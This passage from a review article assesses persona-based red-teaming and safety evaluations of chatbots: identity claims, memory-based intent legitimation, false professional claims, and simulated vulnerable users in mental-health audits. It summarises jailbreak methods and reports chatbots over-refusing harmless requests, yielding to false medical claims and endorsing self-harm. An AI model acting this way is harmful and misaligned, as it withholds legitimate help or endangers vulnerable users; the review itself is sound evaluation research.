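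The everyday requests from Dolly are also an easy test of whether the model refuses harmless prompts. Many of the training prompts presumably mention a job or a hobby, use slang, or ask about the past, and a model could learn to refuse anything written that way. Dolly requests have few of these features, so they might not reveal the problem. A harder test would have the same personas ask harmless questions in the same style. The AutoRed experiment lacked a similar test.

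Llama 3.1 8B shows why a fixed set of attacks is not enough to judge a defence. After training, it refused 86.5% of the human-written prompts, but PCAP still reached nearly every goal. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the training raised the average number of queries per goal from 28.5 to 81.7 and cut the share of queries that succeeded from about 26% to 4%. Someone who tries once or twice would therefore fail much more often, but a persistent automated attacker would still succeed.

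Granite and Qwen resisted the new attacks much better. When Granite 3.3 8B attacked the trained version of itself, the ASR fell from 100% to 33.7%, even though the average number of queries rose from 85 to 433. But the new attacks appear to have used the same 50 goals as the training prompts, and the training refusals named those goals. Some of the improvement could come from the models recognising the requests rather than the tactics, so a test with new goals would be more convincing.

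These results don't show that personas make better training data, because Morasso and colleagues did not train a model on 300 prompts from ordinary Tree of Attacks, on prompts written with cards but no personas, or on the plain requests. Any of these might have worked just as well. Comparing them would take little computing time, since training a Granite or Llama adapter took less than three hours on one graphics processor.

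## Tests that change only who the user says they are

A persona-written prompt can succeed because of its wording, its subject, its tactic or the job it mentions. Attack-generation experiments can't separate these causes because the attacker model changes them all at once. To learn whether a target responds to identity itself, a tester has to keep the request fixed and change only the statement about the user.

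### How a paired test works

The tester sends each request twice, once alone and once after a sentence such as "I am a nurse". Let y_i be 1 if the target refuses request i and 0 if it answers. For n requests, the effect of the identity on refusals is

effect = (1/n) × Σ [y_i(identity) − y_i(no identity)]

Suppose a model refuses 12 of 100 requests only when the prompt includes the identity, and 4 only when it doesn't. The refusal rate is then 8 percentage points higher with the identity. If identity made no difference, the 16 requests whose outcome changed should split about evenly, but a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

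Any added or altered sentence can change an answer, so the test also needs controls. Paraphrases of the request show how often the outcome changes when only the wording changes. A neutral remark about the user shows the effect of adding any personal detail at all.

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested AI agents on 176 tasks, each in a harmful and a harmless version. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no information about the user, 38.1% with a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches films and travels, and 46.0% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. More than half of the 18-point rise came from the ordinary biography. Without that middle condition, the whole rise would have seemed to be a reaction to the mental health condition.

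### Refusals when the prompt names a group

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of identity with other causes of refusal. It covers 16 open models, nine phrasings, three harmless tasks and 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers drew random pairs of persona and phrasing for each text.

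| Task | Mean refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 1.4% | 0–12.6% |
| Politeness | 5.6% | 0–35.7% |
| Offensiveness | 14.7% | 0–87.4% |

Refusal rates, averaged over tasks and models, ranged from 4.2% for the persona of an able-bodied person to 14.7% for that of a Black person. The persona of a White person had the second-highest rate, 12.3%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then estimated how much each factor shifted the refusal rate. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. They concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of personas.

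Averages over all models hide some large effects. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5 32B refused 17.3% of prompts with a persona and none without one. Its refusals also depended on phrasing. Nearly all of them came from the third of prompts that let it answer freely, 52% of which it refused. The two Llama 2 models refused less often when they could answer freely, so these opposite effects partly cancel in the overall ranking.

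These results are only indirect evidence of how the target treats users who state their identity, because the prompts ask about a persona instead of assigning one to the user. A typical prompt asks whether "a Black person" would classify a text as offensive. A model that declines may be avoiding a guess about the opinions of a whole group, which is different from refusing to help a Black user.

### Identity and factual answers

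In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed first-person descriptions of the user before factual questions from five public test sets and compared six models' accuracy with and without them. Some descriptions suited the question, and others were picked at random from a large public collection.

Random descriptions reduced accuracy most for Claude 3 Sonnet, the older of the two Sonnet models tested. Its accuracy fell from 40% to 18% on biomedical questions and from 88% to 60% on trivia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 9 points on the biomedical questions but almost nothing on trivia. These tests included a system instruction to answer objectively. Without it, the losses were generally larger.

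Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding a random description of the user had changed whether the model's answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user, and in 65 it refused on ethical grounds. In one of the ethical refusals, a user described as a safecracker asked which country calls its parliament the Vouli, and the model declined to help with illegal activities. Because the sample includes only cases where correctness changed, the counts show the relative frequency of these failures but not how often they occur in general use.

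The user's identity may not have caused the mistakes. Language models also make mistakes when a prompt contains other kinds of irrelevant text, and the experiment had no condition with an irrelevant sentence that didn't describe the user. Descriptions that suit the question can contain hints. For a question about where the scientist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, one sample description mentions research at German universities. If accuracy rises after such a sentence, the model may be using the hint rather than responding to the user's expertise.

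### Personal context and harmful requests

Ordinary facts about a user can also make a harmful request look innocent. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, call this "intent legitimation". They gave chatbots with long-term memory harmless histories of ten fictional users, covering their work, hobbies and plans. They then sent the chatbots harmful requests from existing safety tests, with or without three retrieved memories. In one example, memories of hiking led the chatbot to treat a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

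The share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose with all five models and all five memory systems. For GPT-4o, it rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. Guo and colleagues report relative increases from 15.8% (23.1% to 26.8%) to 243.7% (9.0% to 30.9%).

They also added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or illness, to the histories. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly in the category of harm that matched the theme, and other categories stayed level or fell. This is good evidence that the content of the memories matters, not just the extra text. In a separate part of the study, a language model rewrote the requests to suit each user, so the effect of identity there can't be separated from the effect of wording.

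Yildirim found the opposite effect in agents. With the biography and the mental health sentence, DeepSeek 3.2 refused 61.9% of harmful tasks, up from 47.7% with no biography. The two results are compatible if context helps an attacker only when it offers an innocent explanation for the request. A hiking trip can explain a question about fire, but a liking for films doesn't explain a request for help with fraud. The studies also used different models, tasks and judges, so this explanation still needs a direct test. When Yildirim added a standard jailbreak instruction, DeepSeek refused none of the harmful tasks, with or without a biography.

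### Claimed professions

Models are more likely to accept a false medical claim when it seems to come from a doctor. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, pairing each of 500 medical questions with one false claim. The user presented as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson. In the harder version, the model first answered correctly and the user then disputed the answer.

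| Claimed role | Model accepts the false claim | Odds relative to a layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 5.1% | 1 |
| Nurse | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| Medical student | 8.2% | 2.19 |
| Physician | 9.0% | 2.62 |

The odds in the last column differ more than the raw percentages because they come from a statistical model that compares roles within the same question and target. The order of the roles doesn't follow medical rank, since students were more persuasive than nurses. Mistral Small gave in to students 13.1% of the time and to physicians 8.5% of the time. The physician's opening, "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", expresses certainty as well as a role, so a stricter test would word every role's opening with equal certainty.

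Models that defer to a user on a disputed fact may still give that user safety warnings. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 50 harmless safety questions, such as why bleach and ammonia shouldn't be mixed. The models included a warning in 90.8% of answers to an anonymous user, 94.4% to a claimed physician and 89.6% to a claimed researcher. Neither profession clearly reduced warnings, although the interval for researchers is wide enough to include a 60% cut in the odds. Claimed patients received warnings 99.2% of the time, but their opening line said that they had "just" received a prescription, even when the question was about something unrelated, such as ladders, so Sadi and colleagues do not attribute that result to being a patient.

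In cybersecurity, claiming to be authorised may make a refusal more likely. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from students defending computer systems in an official competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as those saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. This difference alone proves little, because students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive.

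When Campbell and colleagues removed the authorisation, the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7%. But they appear to have rewritten only the prompts that the models had refused. Some of these might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and any new refusals among the prompts that had already succeeded would have been missed. Judging by the overall rates, only about 140 prompts mentioned authorisation, so the drop amounts to roughly 11 refusals. A fair test would rewrite all 140 twice, once with the authorisation and once without.

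When an attacker model writing as a professional opens with a job title, the title could help or hurt the attack, depending on the subject and the target. These experiments don't show which, because none of them compares several claimed professions on both harmful requests and harmless versions of the same requests.

### Stating an identity and sounding like one

A persona can change both who the user claims to be and how the prompt is worded. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tried to separate the two by stating the user's race or nationality in some prompts and writing the instruction in a matching dialect in others. The models had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused.

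Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a jailbreak, because refusals almost disappeared when the prompt used dialect instead of a stated identity. For African American English, their counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that leaving out the stated identity was enough to remove most refusals. Nearly all the refusals were "soft" ones, such as asking for the full prompt. There were 630 of these for the stated Black identity, 116 for the dialect, and 95 for standard English with no stated identity. Singaporean English, however, had only 16, well below standard English.

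A test that signals the user's identity in only one way provides weak evidence. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six common signals, including names and explicit statements, on seven models. The responses were highly correlated overall, but the choice of signal could change the conclusions about bias.

### Two errors to count

Suppose 100 people each claim to be a penetration tester, someone hired to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. They send the same request for a script that checks a login page for weak passwords. Ninety are telling the truth and ten are lying. The target sees identical text, so it can't treat the two groups differently. If it helps 80% of the time, the expected results are:

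| | Target helps | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 72 get appropriate help | 18 wrongly refused |
| Claim is false | 8 get harmful help | 2 correctly refused |

An attack success rate covers only the bottom row. A stricter target that helped 30% of the time would cut harmful help from 8 cases to 3, but it would also turn away 63 legitimate testers instead of 18. Which is better depends on the stakes. If q is the share of false claims, H the harm from helping an impostor and B the benefit of helping a real professional, helping is better on average when

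q × H < (1 − q) × B

If 10% of users' claims about who they are are false, answering does more good than harm on average as long as the harm from answering an attacker is less than nine times the benefit of answering an honest user. A claim should lower the estimated chance that the user is an attacker only if honest users make it more often than attackers do, and anyone can type it.

Yildirim's paired tasks measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the biography with the mental health sentence raised refusals of harmful tasks from 88.6% to 92.0% and refusals of harmless tasks from 19.3% to 32.4%. Refusals of harmful tasks had less room to rise, but a report on those tasks alone would have shown only a gain in safety.

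The data company Scale AI counts both errors in its own tests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes graders who rate the request before they see the answer, then rate how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm. Testers also write four versions of each topic to check that the target model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Users get no credit for claiming to be penetration testers. Yet a working scanner counts as a medium problem if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target, even though a user can falsely claim to own code as easily as they can claim a job title.

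### When a different answer is a fault

If prompts that mention nursing succeed more often, that is a finding about the target. No nurse took part in the test, so it can't show that nurses are riskier users than, say, builders. There is a strong case for calling such a difference a defect when the question is factual because, as Akpinar and colleagues argue, a model may adapt its phrasing to the user but should keep the facts the same.

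*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) extends the argument to leniency. Refusals fell by 15.6% when the prompt identified the speaker as blind. With Claude, they rose by 20% when it identified the speaker as straight and the person targeted as bisexual. The paper treats both as faults, since extra latitude stereotypes a group as weak and extra scrutiny penalises people for who they are. Jokes are a harder case than trivia, though, because many people think a joke's meaning depends partly on who tells it.

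Sometimes the right answer depends on who is asking. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a class of responses that are safe for the general population but dangerous for a particular group. A fasting plan, for example, could be dangerous for someone with diabetes. The user's profession can matter too. A doctor who asks about the maximum dose of a sedative can use monitoring details that most people don't need. The maximum dose itself should be the same for everyone, and the model should refuse a request for a dose to slip into someone's drink, whatever the user's job. A tester can handle such cases by writing down the right answer for each identity before running the test, then counting departures from those answers instead of differences between identities.

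False claims of expertise are also usually riskier than false claims of vulnerability. A false claim of expertise may lead the target to give more detail, whereas an attacker usually gains nothing by claiming an illness, because it calls for more caution. A target can therefore accept claims of vulnerability fairly safely, provided that caution doesn't turn into needless refusal. For claims of expertise, the service around the model could check credentials and pass on a verified role. Campbell and colleagues point out that authorisation in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to roles. A verified role and a typed claim are therefore separate test conditions, and a target that treats them alike has a fault even if its answers never vary between professions.

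## Simulated patients and vulnerable users in long conversations

A chatbot can harm users who state no identity and want nothing harmful. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might ask whether they locked the door, feel better when the chatbot reassures them, and ask again an hour later. Each reply is kind, but repeated reassurance can keep the disorder going. A test with one question and one answer would miss this, so researchers have language models play vulnerable users over whole conversations.

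### How a simulated conversation works

In these tests, a user simulator replaces the attacker model. It receives a profile of the person it will play, writes the opening message and answers the chatbot's replies in character until the conversation reaches a limit or the simulator ends it. A judge model then scores the transcript.

A turn score covers one user message and the reply to it, and shows when a conversation went wrong. A conversation score covers the whole transcript, so it can penalize repetition. For example, "I'm always here for you" is harmless once, but less so when the chatbot gives such a reply for the tenth time to someone who has stopped seeing friends.

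### SIM-VAIL and its 30 profiles

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built SIM-VAIL, an audit that combines five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The intents are:

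- to have a belief confirmed
- to get reassurance that makes avoidance easier
- to rely on the chatbot emotionally
- to play down symptoms
- to get permission or help for a risky action
- to glorify distress or an extreme state

Three psychiatrists among the authors wrote 30 profiles, one for each pairing of a vulnerability with an intent. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) gives the simulator's instructions in full. For example, the depressed user who wants reassurance has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy, and keeps asking whether it is okay to take a break from treatment or from other people. The instructions forbid the simulator from asking for methods of self-harm, violence or crime, so any chatbot failure occurs without an openly forbidden request.

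Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. The targets were nine chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, with three conversations for each combination and 810 in total. A conversation ended after ten turns, or sooner if the simulator judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations and Sonnet 4.5 scored the single turns. Both models used 13 scales related to mental health. The main scale was "concerning behaviour", from 1 to 10.

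The person in the profile isn't malicious, but the simulator still works as an attacker because it is instructed to plan messages likely to draw out a safety failure. The scores therefore describe how chatbots respond under steady pressure and don't estimate how often real patients get bad responses.

Scores for concerning behaviour were highest with psychosis and mania, lower with depression and insecure attachment, and lowest with OCD. Responses were most concerning when the user's intent was glorification, emotional reliance or risky actions, and least concerning when it was reassurance. Responses to psychologically healthy users with the same six intents scored significantly lower, so the intents alone don't explain the results.

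Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. All nine models are now out of date. Claude's lead should be treated with some caution, because the same model also played the user. When Weilnhammer and colleagues audited Claude again with GPT-5 as simulator and judge, its average rose to 1.9. They compared this with GPT-5's 3.02 from the original audit and concluded that Claude's lead was real. A fair comparison would also run the second audit on the other eight chatbots.

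### What crossing the profiles reveals

Combining every entry on one list with every entry on another is called a crossed design. Its advantage is easiest to see with invented scores for four users:

| | Wants reassurance | Plans a risky action |
|---|---|---|
| OCD | 2 | 6 |
| Mania | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a tester has only two personas, a user with OCD who wants reassurance and a manic user who plans something risky. Their scores differ by 4 points, but the tester can't tell whether the condition or the intent is responsible. Testing all four combinations of condition and intent shows that changing the intent adds 4 points for OCD but only 1 for mania. The difference between those effects, (6 − 2) − (6 − 5) = 3, is the interaction, which can't be measured with any single persona.

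SIM-VAIL found interactions of this kind. Users with OCD generally drew low scores, except when they relied on the chatbot emotionally or wanted help with risky actions. Glorifying suffering was especially dangerous when the user was also depressed, as the chatbots' replies then did more to enable self-harm. A tester whose only depressed persona wanted reassurance would have missed that.

The published statistics also show how much the combinations matter. In a balanced design, each factor's F statistic multiplied by its degrees of freedom is proportional to the variation it explains.

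| Source of variation | F × degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 819 |
| Vulnerability | 423 |
| Vulnerability combined with intent | 348 |
| Vulnerability combined with chatbot | 149 |
| Intent | 133 |
| Intent combined with chatbot | 92 |

The choice of chatbot mattered most. Particular combinations of vulnerability and intent accounted for about 38% (348 out of 904) of the variation among the 30 profiles, far more than intent alone.

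In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika, an app that offers a simulated friend or partner. They used nine personas of five types: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), eating disorders, and identification with "incels", an online subculture of men resentful about their lack of sexual partners. They did not run every persona through every scenario. Each type had four scenarios of its own, such as drinking to cope with trauma or being secretive about eating, and all nine personas also went through five shared scenarios, including infidelity and financial disclosure.

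Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate was 26.6% for eating disorders and 7.3% for anxiety, which makes Replika look much more harmful to people with eating disorders. But the published percentages fit 32 exchanges for each of a clinical type's own scenarios, so they can be converted back into counts.

| Persona type | Harmful replies in total | In the type's own scenarios | Everywhere else |
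|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 99 | 72 | 27 |
| PTSD | 54 | 29 | 25 |
| Depression | 43 | 19 | 24 |
| Anxiety | 27 | 0 | 27 |

Outside their own scenarios, the four types received almost the same number of harmful replies. The difference between them comes from the scenarios, so it isn't evidence that Replika responds differently to each type of user. It is impossible to know how the anxious persona would have fared in a conversation about skipping meals. The result is still useful to a developer, because the scenarios may well reflect real differences in what these users talk about.

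Each list of traits added to the grid multiplies the number of conversations. Adding three age groups and two genders to SIM-VAIL would raise the total from 810 conversations to 4,860. The grid also gives every combination equal weight, although some must be rare among real users, so an average over the grid doesn't describe any actual group of patients.

### How risk changes during a conversation

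In SIM-VAIL, chatbots' scores for concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery after a bad start. They argue that a chatbot's supportive replies can strengthen the problem behind the user's messages, and that those messages then invite more such replies.

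Scores could rise without a loop. A simulator told to provoke a failure may push harder over time, or a chatbot may get worse whatever the user writes. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee raised the second possibility and suggested changing individual messages to see what followed.

Weilnhammer and colleagues then ran two such experiments on about 500 conversations, starting from the first reply that scored 7 or more. Rewriting the user's previous message to be calmer made the chatbot's reply much less concerning. Replacing the chatbot's reply with a safer one improved its later replies, but only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale over the next five turns. The simulator kept its assigned goal in both versions, and a real person might have calmed down more.

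The paper also argues that filters that check one response at a time largely miss this kind of harm, but its own scores give some reason to doubt this. The judge scored each turn without seeing the earlier conversation, yet a conversation's average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole transcript. Much of the concerning behaviour was evidently visible in single exchanges. A filter might therefore recognise those exchanges without seeing the whole conversation, although a test may still need a long conversation to reach them.

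### Changing only the user's next reply

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) controlled the conversation more tightly. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, each with an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later, and a description of a safe response. When the chatbot reached a certain point, such as refusing a request, the program copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction from the teenager, such as accepting the refusal or pressing the chatbot emotionally. The copies were identical up to that point, so any later differences must come from the reaction or from chance.

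The scenarios varied in how much the teenager disclosed, whether they accepted outside help, and how they responded to a refusal, which gave 983 versions. Eighteen chatbots, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were tested with or without an instruction that the user was a teenager. This produced 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges.

A judge model applied 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable ones without the instruction and 24.9% with it. These figures are high partly because a chatbot that failed a criterion in any copy of a scenario was counted as failing it for the whole scenario. The instruction cut failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

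The user's reactions strongly affected failure rates on some criteria. When the chatbot did not have the instruction, a user pushing back after a refusal raised failure rates by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and 11.8 for mental health diagnosis. A user declining outside help raised the failure rate for emotional dependence by 17.6 points, but by only 1.6 points when the chatbot had the instruction. Some chatbots wrote out their reasoning before replying. When that reasoning identified a risk but rejected a required step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had refused it.

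The teenager could push back only against chatbots that set a limit, so the pushback results apply only to those chatbots. Part of the increase may come from asking twice. In some copies, the teenager reworded the request without emotional pressure, and comparing those with the pushback copies would separate the two effects.

SIM-VAIL compares kinds of people and what they want, while SAFE-Teen keeps the person and situation the same and compares what that person does next. A developer could use SIM-VAIL to decide which users need attention, and the SAFE-Teen method to find the point in a conversation where the chatbot stops responding safely.

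### Patients with simulated inner states

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated courses of therapy for alcohol use disorder. They created 15 personas by combining five types of patient, taken from a survey of people with alcohol dependence, with three stages of readiness to change. More common types took part more often, so the averages reflect the patient population better than if all types appeared equally often.

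Before each reply, the simulator updated ratings of ten internal states, such as hopelessness and craving. Between weekly sessions, it wrote a journal entry and chose any harmful events that seemed plausible, such as relapse, dropping out or suicide. Six "therapists" (four chatbots, a model made deliberately cruel and an official self-help booklet) each received 30 patients for up to four sessions. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because many simulated patients dropped out or died.

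ChatGPT without special instructions had the fewest harmful events, 217, compared with 362 for the same model instructed to practise a recognised form of therapy. The booklet had the most, 489. Excluding the cruel model, 13 of 150 simulated patients (nearly 9%) died by suicide within four simulated weeks, far more than anyone would expect in real treatment. The numbers may still help to compare chatbots, but they clearly depend on how the simulator models a plausible week.

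Steenstra and colleagues describe in detail conversations in which the Character.AI chatbot developed a simulated patient's dark metaphors until the patient seemed to lose touch with reality, which they call "AI psychosis". But one of the people who rated the transcripts for realism complained of a "metaphor argument" between two AIs stuck in a loop. The simulator and the chatbot are both language models that tend to use extended metaphors, so the pattern could be a danger to real patients or a result of that shared tendency. Only conversations with real people could show which explanation is right.

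### Clients written as attackers

*Do No Harm* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated counselling clients, each with a hidden harmful goal, to red-team eight target models. The attacker model, a Llama model with its refusals removed, adapted its approach to the target's replies. Its attack success rate was between 67% and 88% across the targets, and on each target it was higher than that of any of four rival attacks.

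That rate counts every response except a refusal as a success for the attacker, including cautious answers. This rule is doubtful in counselling, where a careful and sympathetic answer may be much better for a distressed person than a refusal. A second judge, which checked for specific kinds of harm, put the rate at 71% to 89%. It found what Xu and colleagues call toxic empathy, meaning sympathy that endorses harmful behaviour, in 44% of cases, compared with 25% for the best rival attack. This difference is better evidence that the client personas expose a particular weakness, although the rival attacks also used different tactics.

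Xu and colleagues built the simulated clients from public and synthetic counselling dialogues. They used no actual therapy transcripts, so the simulation's link to real clients is weaker than the use of counselling dialogues suggests.

### Who checked that the users were realistic

| Study | Who wrote the profiles | Who judged realism | Blinding | Not validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 27 doctors, on single exchanges | Blind to profile, chatbot and judge's score | Fit between user and profile |
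| Steenstra and colleagues | The researchers, from survey data | Six professionals and three students | None: raters saw the full profile | Inner states and later events |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Language models | One psychologist, on descriptions only | None described | Resemblance of the conversations to real users' |
| Xu and colleagues | A language model, from counselling dialogues | Annotators with clinical experience | Blind to attack method | Resemblance to real clients |
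| Mock and colleagues | Clinicians | Four clinicians, on 10 conversations | Blind to simulator | Resemblance to real teenagers |

SIM-VAIL has the largest human check of its simulated users, added during peer review. A referee objected in the *Peer Review File* that the study had too little human validation, and the journal's editors asked for more than one expert. The 27 doctors then gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges. They scored the simulated user's messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial.

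The doctors didn't know the profile, so it couldn't influence them, but they also couldn't tell whether a user meant to have psychosis resembled someone with psychosis. They saw only one exchange at a time, so they couldn't notice a user who repeated themselves or behaved strangely over ten turns. Ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none named psychiatry.

The same doctors rated how concerning the chatbot's replies were. Their ratings correlated with the judge model's at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an individual clinician. That seems fair, though the clinicians agreed little with one another. A psychiatrist from the research team, who had helped write the profiles, scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely (0.73 on a different measure).

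Steenstra and colleagues did the opposite, showing raters the full profile, the transcript, the simulated thoughts and the journal. Raters could therefore check whether everything was consistent, but they could also be persuaded by explanations that therapists don't see. Even so, the average rating was a modest 3.77 out of 5. The statement that the patient could pass for a real one got 3.47, and one rater compared the dialogue to "a dramatic Disney movie".

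In Xu and colleagues' study, raters compared prompts from different attacks without knowing their source, and preferred those from the simulated clients in 27 of 28 comparisons. But this was an easy test, because the other attacks were general-purpose and not designed to sound like a patient. Clinicians working with Mock and colleagues compared two simulators and rated the chosen one "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the rest, but no teenagers checked the replies.

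Two of the studies also had the simulated users fill in clinical questionnaires. Juneja and Lomidze's personas all scored in the severe or clinical range for their condition, and Steenstra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the hopelessness they assigned and the hopelessness the model reported. These results are evidence that the models understood their persona descriptions, but not that they write like patients, because a model that has just read a description of a severely depressed person can easily choose the matching answers.

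None of these checks asked clinicians to pick out the simulated messages from a mix of real and simulated ones. That would be a much harder test, and it would give the realism scores a baseline, since real messages might not get 5 out of 5 either.

Mistakes by the judge model can matter as much as an unrealistic user. In the companion-app study, the judge agreed with human safety labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges. If about 15% of those exchanges were harmful, as in the full set, a judge that labeled every exchange harmless would have agreed with the human labels about 85% of the time. Juneja and Lomidze found a much higher rate of harmful replies, 35.7%, when they repeated the test on Character.ai, but the judge needs a better check before either rate can be trusted. In SAFE-Teen, the judge matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of cases, but most of those only concerned whether a criterion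 applied. On the 58 cases where both the judge and the clinicians had rated the chatbot's response, chance-corrected agreement was 0.66.

### What expert-written profiles gain and cost

Experts know which ordinary replies can harm particular users. Reassurance helps most worried people but can worsen OCD, and enthusiasm about a new business is fine for most users but dangerous for someone who is manic and hasn't slept for days. A model asked to invent a vulnerable user may well choose an obvious crisis, which chatbots have had the most training to recognise. Experts can also define a good response in advance, as the clinicians did for SAFE-Teen. Without that definition, the judge model has to decide what the chatbot should have done as well as what it did.

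Experts have less control when they choose among profiles written by models. The psychologist in the companion-app study could pick the most convincing description of an eating disorder, but only from those the three models had written. The psychologist chose the version by OpenAI's model every time, so all nine personas came from one source.

Relying on experts to write profiles limits the range of users simulated. Three psychiatrists produced 30 profiles and twelve American clinicians produced 106 scenarios, whereas AutoRed started from 200,000 model-written personas. One of SIM-VAIL's referees pointed out that its profiles describe the core features of each condition, but symptoms vary with gender, ethnicity and education. Weilnhammer and colleagues accept that their simulated users don't capture this variety. Clinicians also mostly know people who come to a clinic, and some of the people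 most dependent on a chatbot may never go to one.

Experts control the instructions, but a language model still writes every message, so ten simulated users with different diagnoses may share its vocabulary and its tendency to explain feelings clearly. Longer profiles won't necessarily make their messages more distinct.

A mixed approach could keep most of the benefit. Clinicians would write the condition, the intent and the correct response. A model would then vary the age, job, culture and way of speaking, and clinicians would check a random sample for versions that no longer make sense. It is still unclear whether expert profiles expose more failures, because none of these studies compared them with model-written ones on the same chatbots. SIM-VAIL would be a good place to make that comparison. A model could write its own version of each of the 30 profiles from the two labels alone, and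 blinded clinicians could rate the conversations from both sets.

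## Comparisons with human red teamers, real users and recorded misuse

The clinicians who checked simulated patients judged whether the patients' messages seemed realistic. A prompt can seem realistic and still be unlike anything the person described would write, so the claim of realism also needs a comparison with what people actually do. Evidence for that comparison comes from human red teamers, ordinary users and people caught misusing a model, but none of it is conclusive.

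### Practitioners who tried persona-written attacks

In 2026, Deng and colleagues watched 11 industry practitioners who evaluate and red-team generative AI at work try PersonaTeaming. Each practitioner first spent about ten minutes rewriting three seed prompts by hand, then ten minutes working with Rainbow Teaming's fixed categories of harm and attack style. They spent the last half hour writing personas and editing the prompts that the attacker model produced from them.

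In the interviews that followed, the participants all described the persona-written prompts as more "organic" than those from the fixed categories, and two called them "more natural and conversational". One participant's persona, a product designer, led to a complaint about time wasted on accessibility and a request for a speech undermining the needs of disabled people, and the target wrote the speech.

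Prompts can sound natural without sounding like they come from a particular group. One participant said that most of the prompts read like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Another said that some were "not necessarily things I would do or say", though plausible and useful for jailbreaking. The participants broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human red teamers or supply realistic data.

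The remark about outsiders has some independent support. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared models' answers in the voice of a group member with answers from real members and from outsiders imitating them. On one type of question, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures) for a White person, 18 of 24 for a person with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for a non-binary person. The suggested cause is that online text rarely records who wrote it, so a phrase such as "the Asian person" mostly appears in text about the group. The study concerned models standing in for research participants, but attacker models learn from the same kind of text.

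The practitioners' preference for personas is harder to interpret. Everyone used the personas last, after 20 minutes of practice, and had three times as long with them as with the fixed categories. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't separate the effect of the personas from the possible benefit of practice or the possible harm of fatigue. Participants also knew which method had produced each prompt. Starting half the participants on personas, and having other people rate the prompts without knowing the method, would have removed most of these problems.

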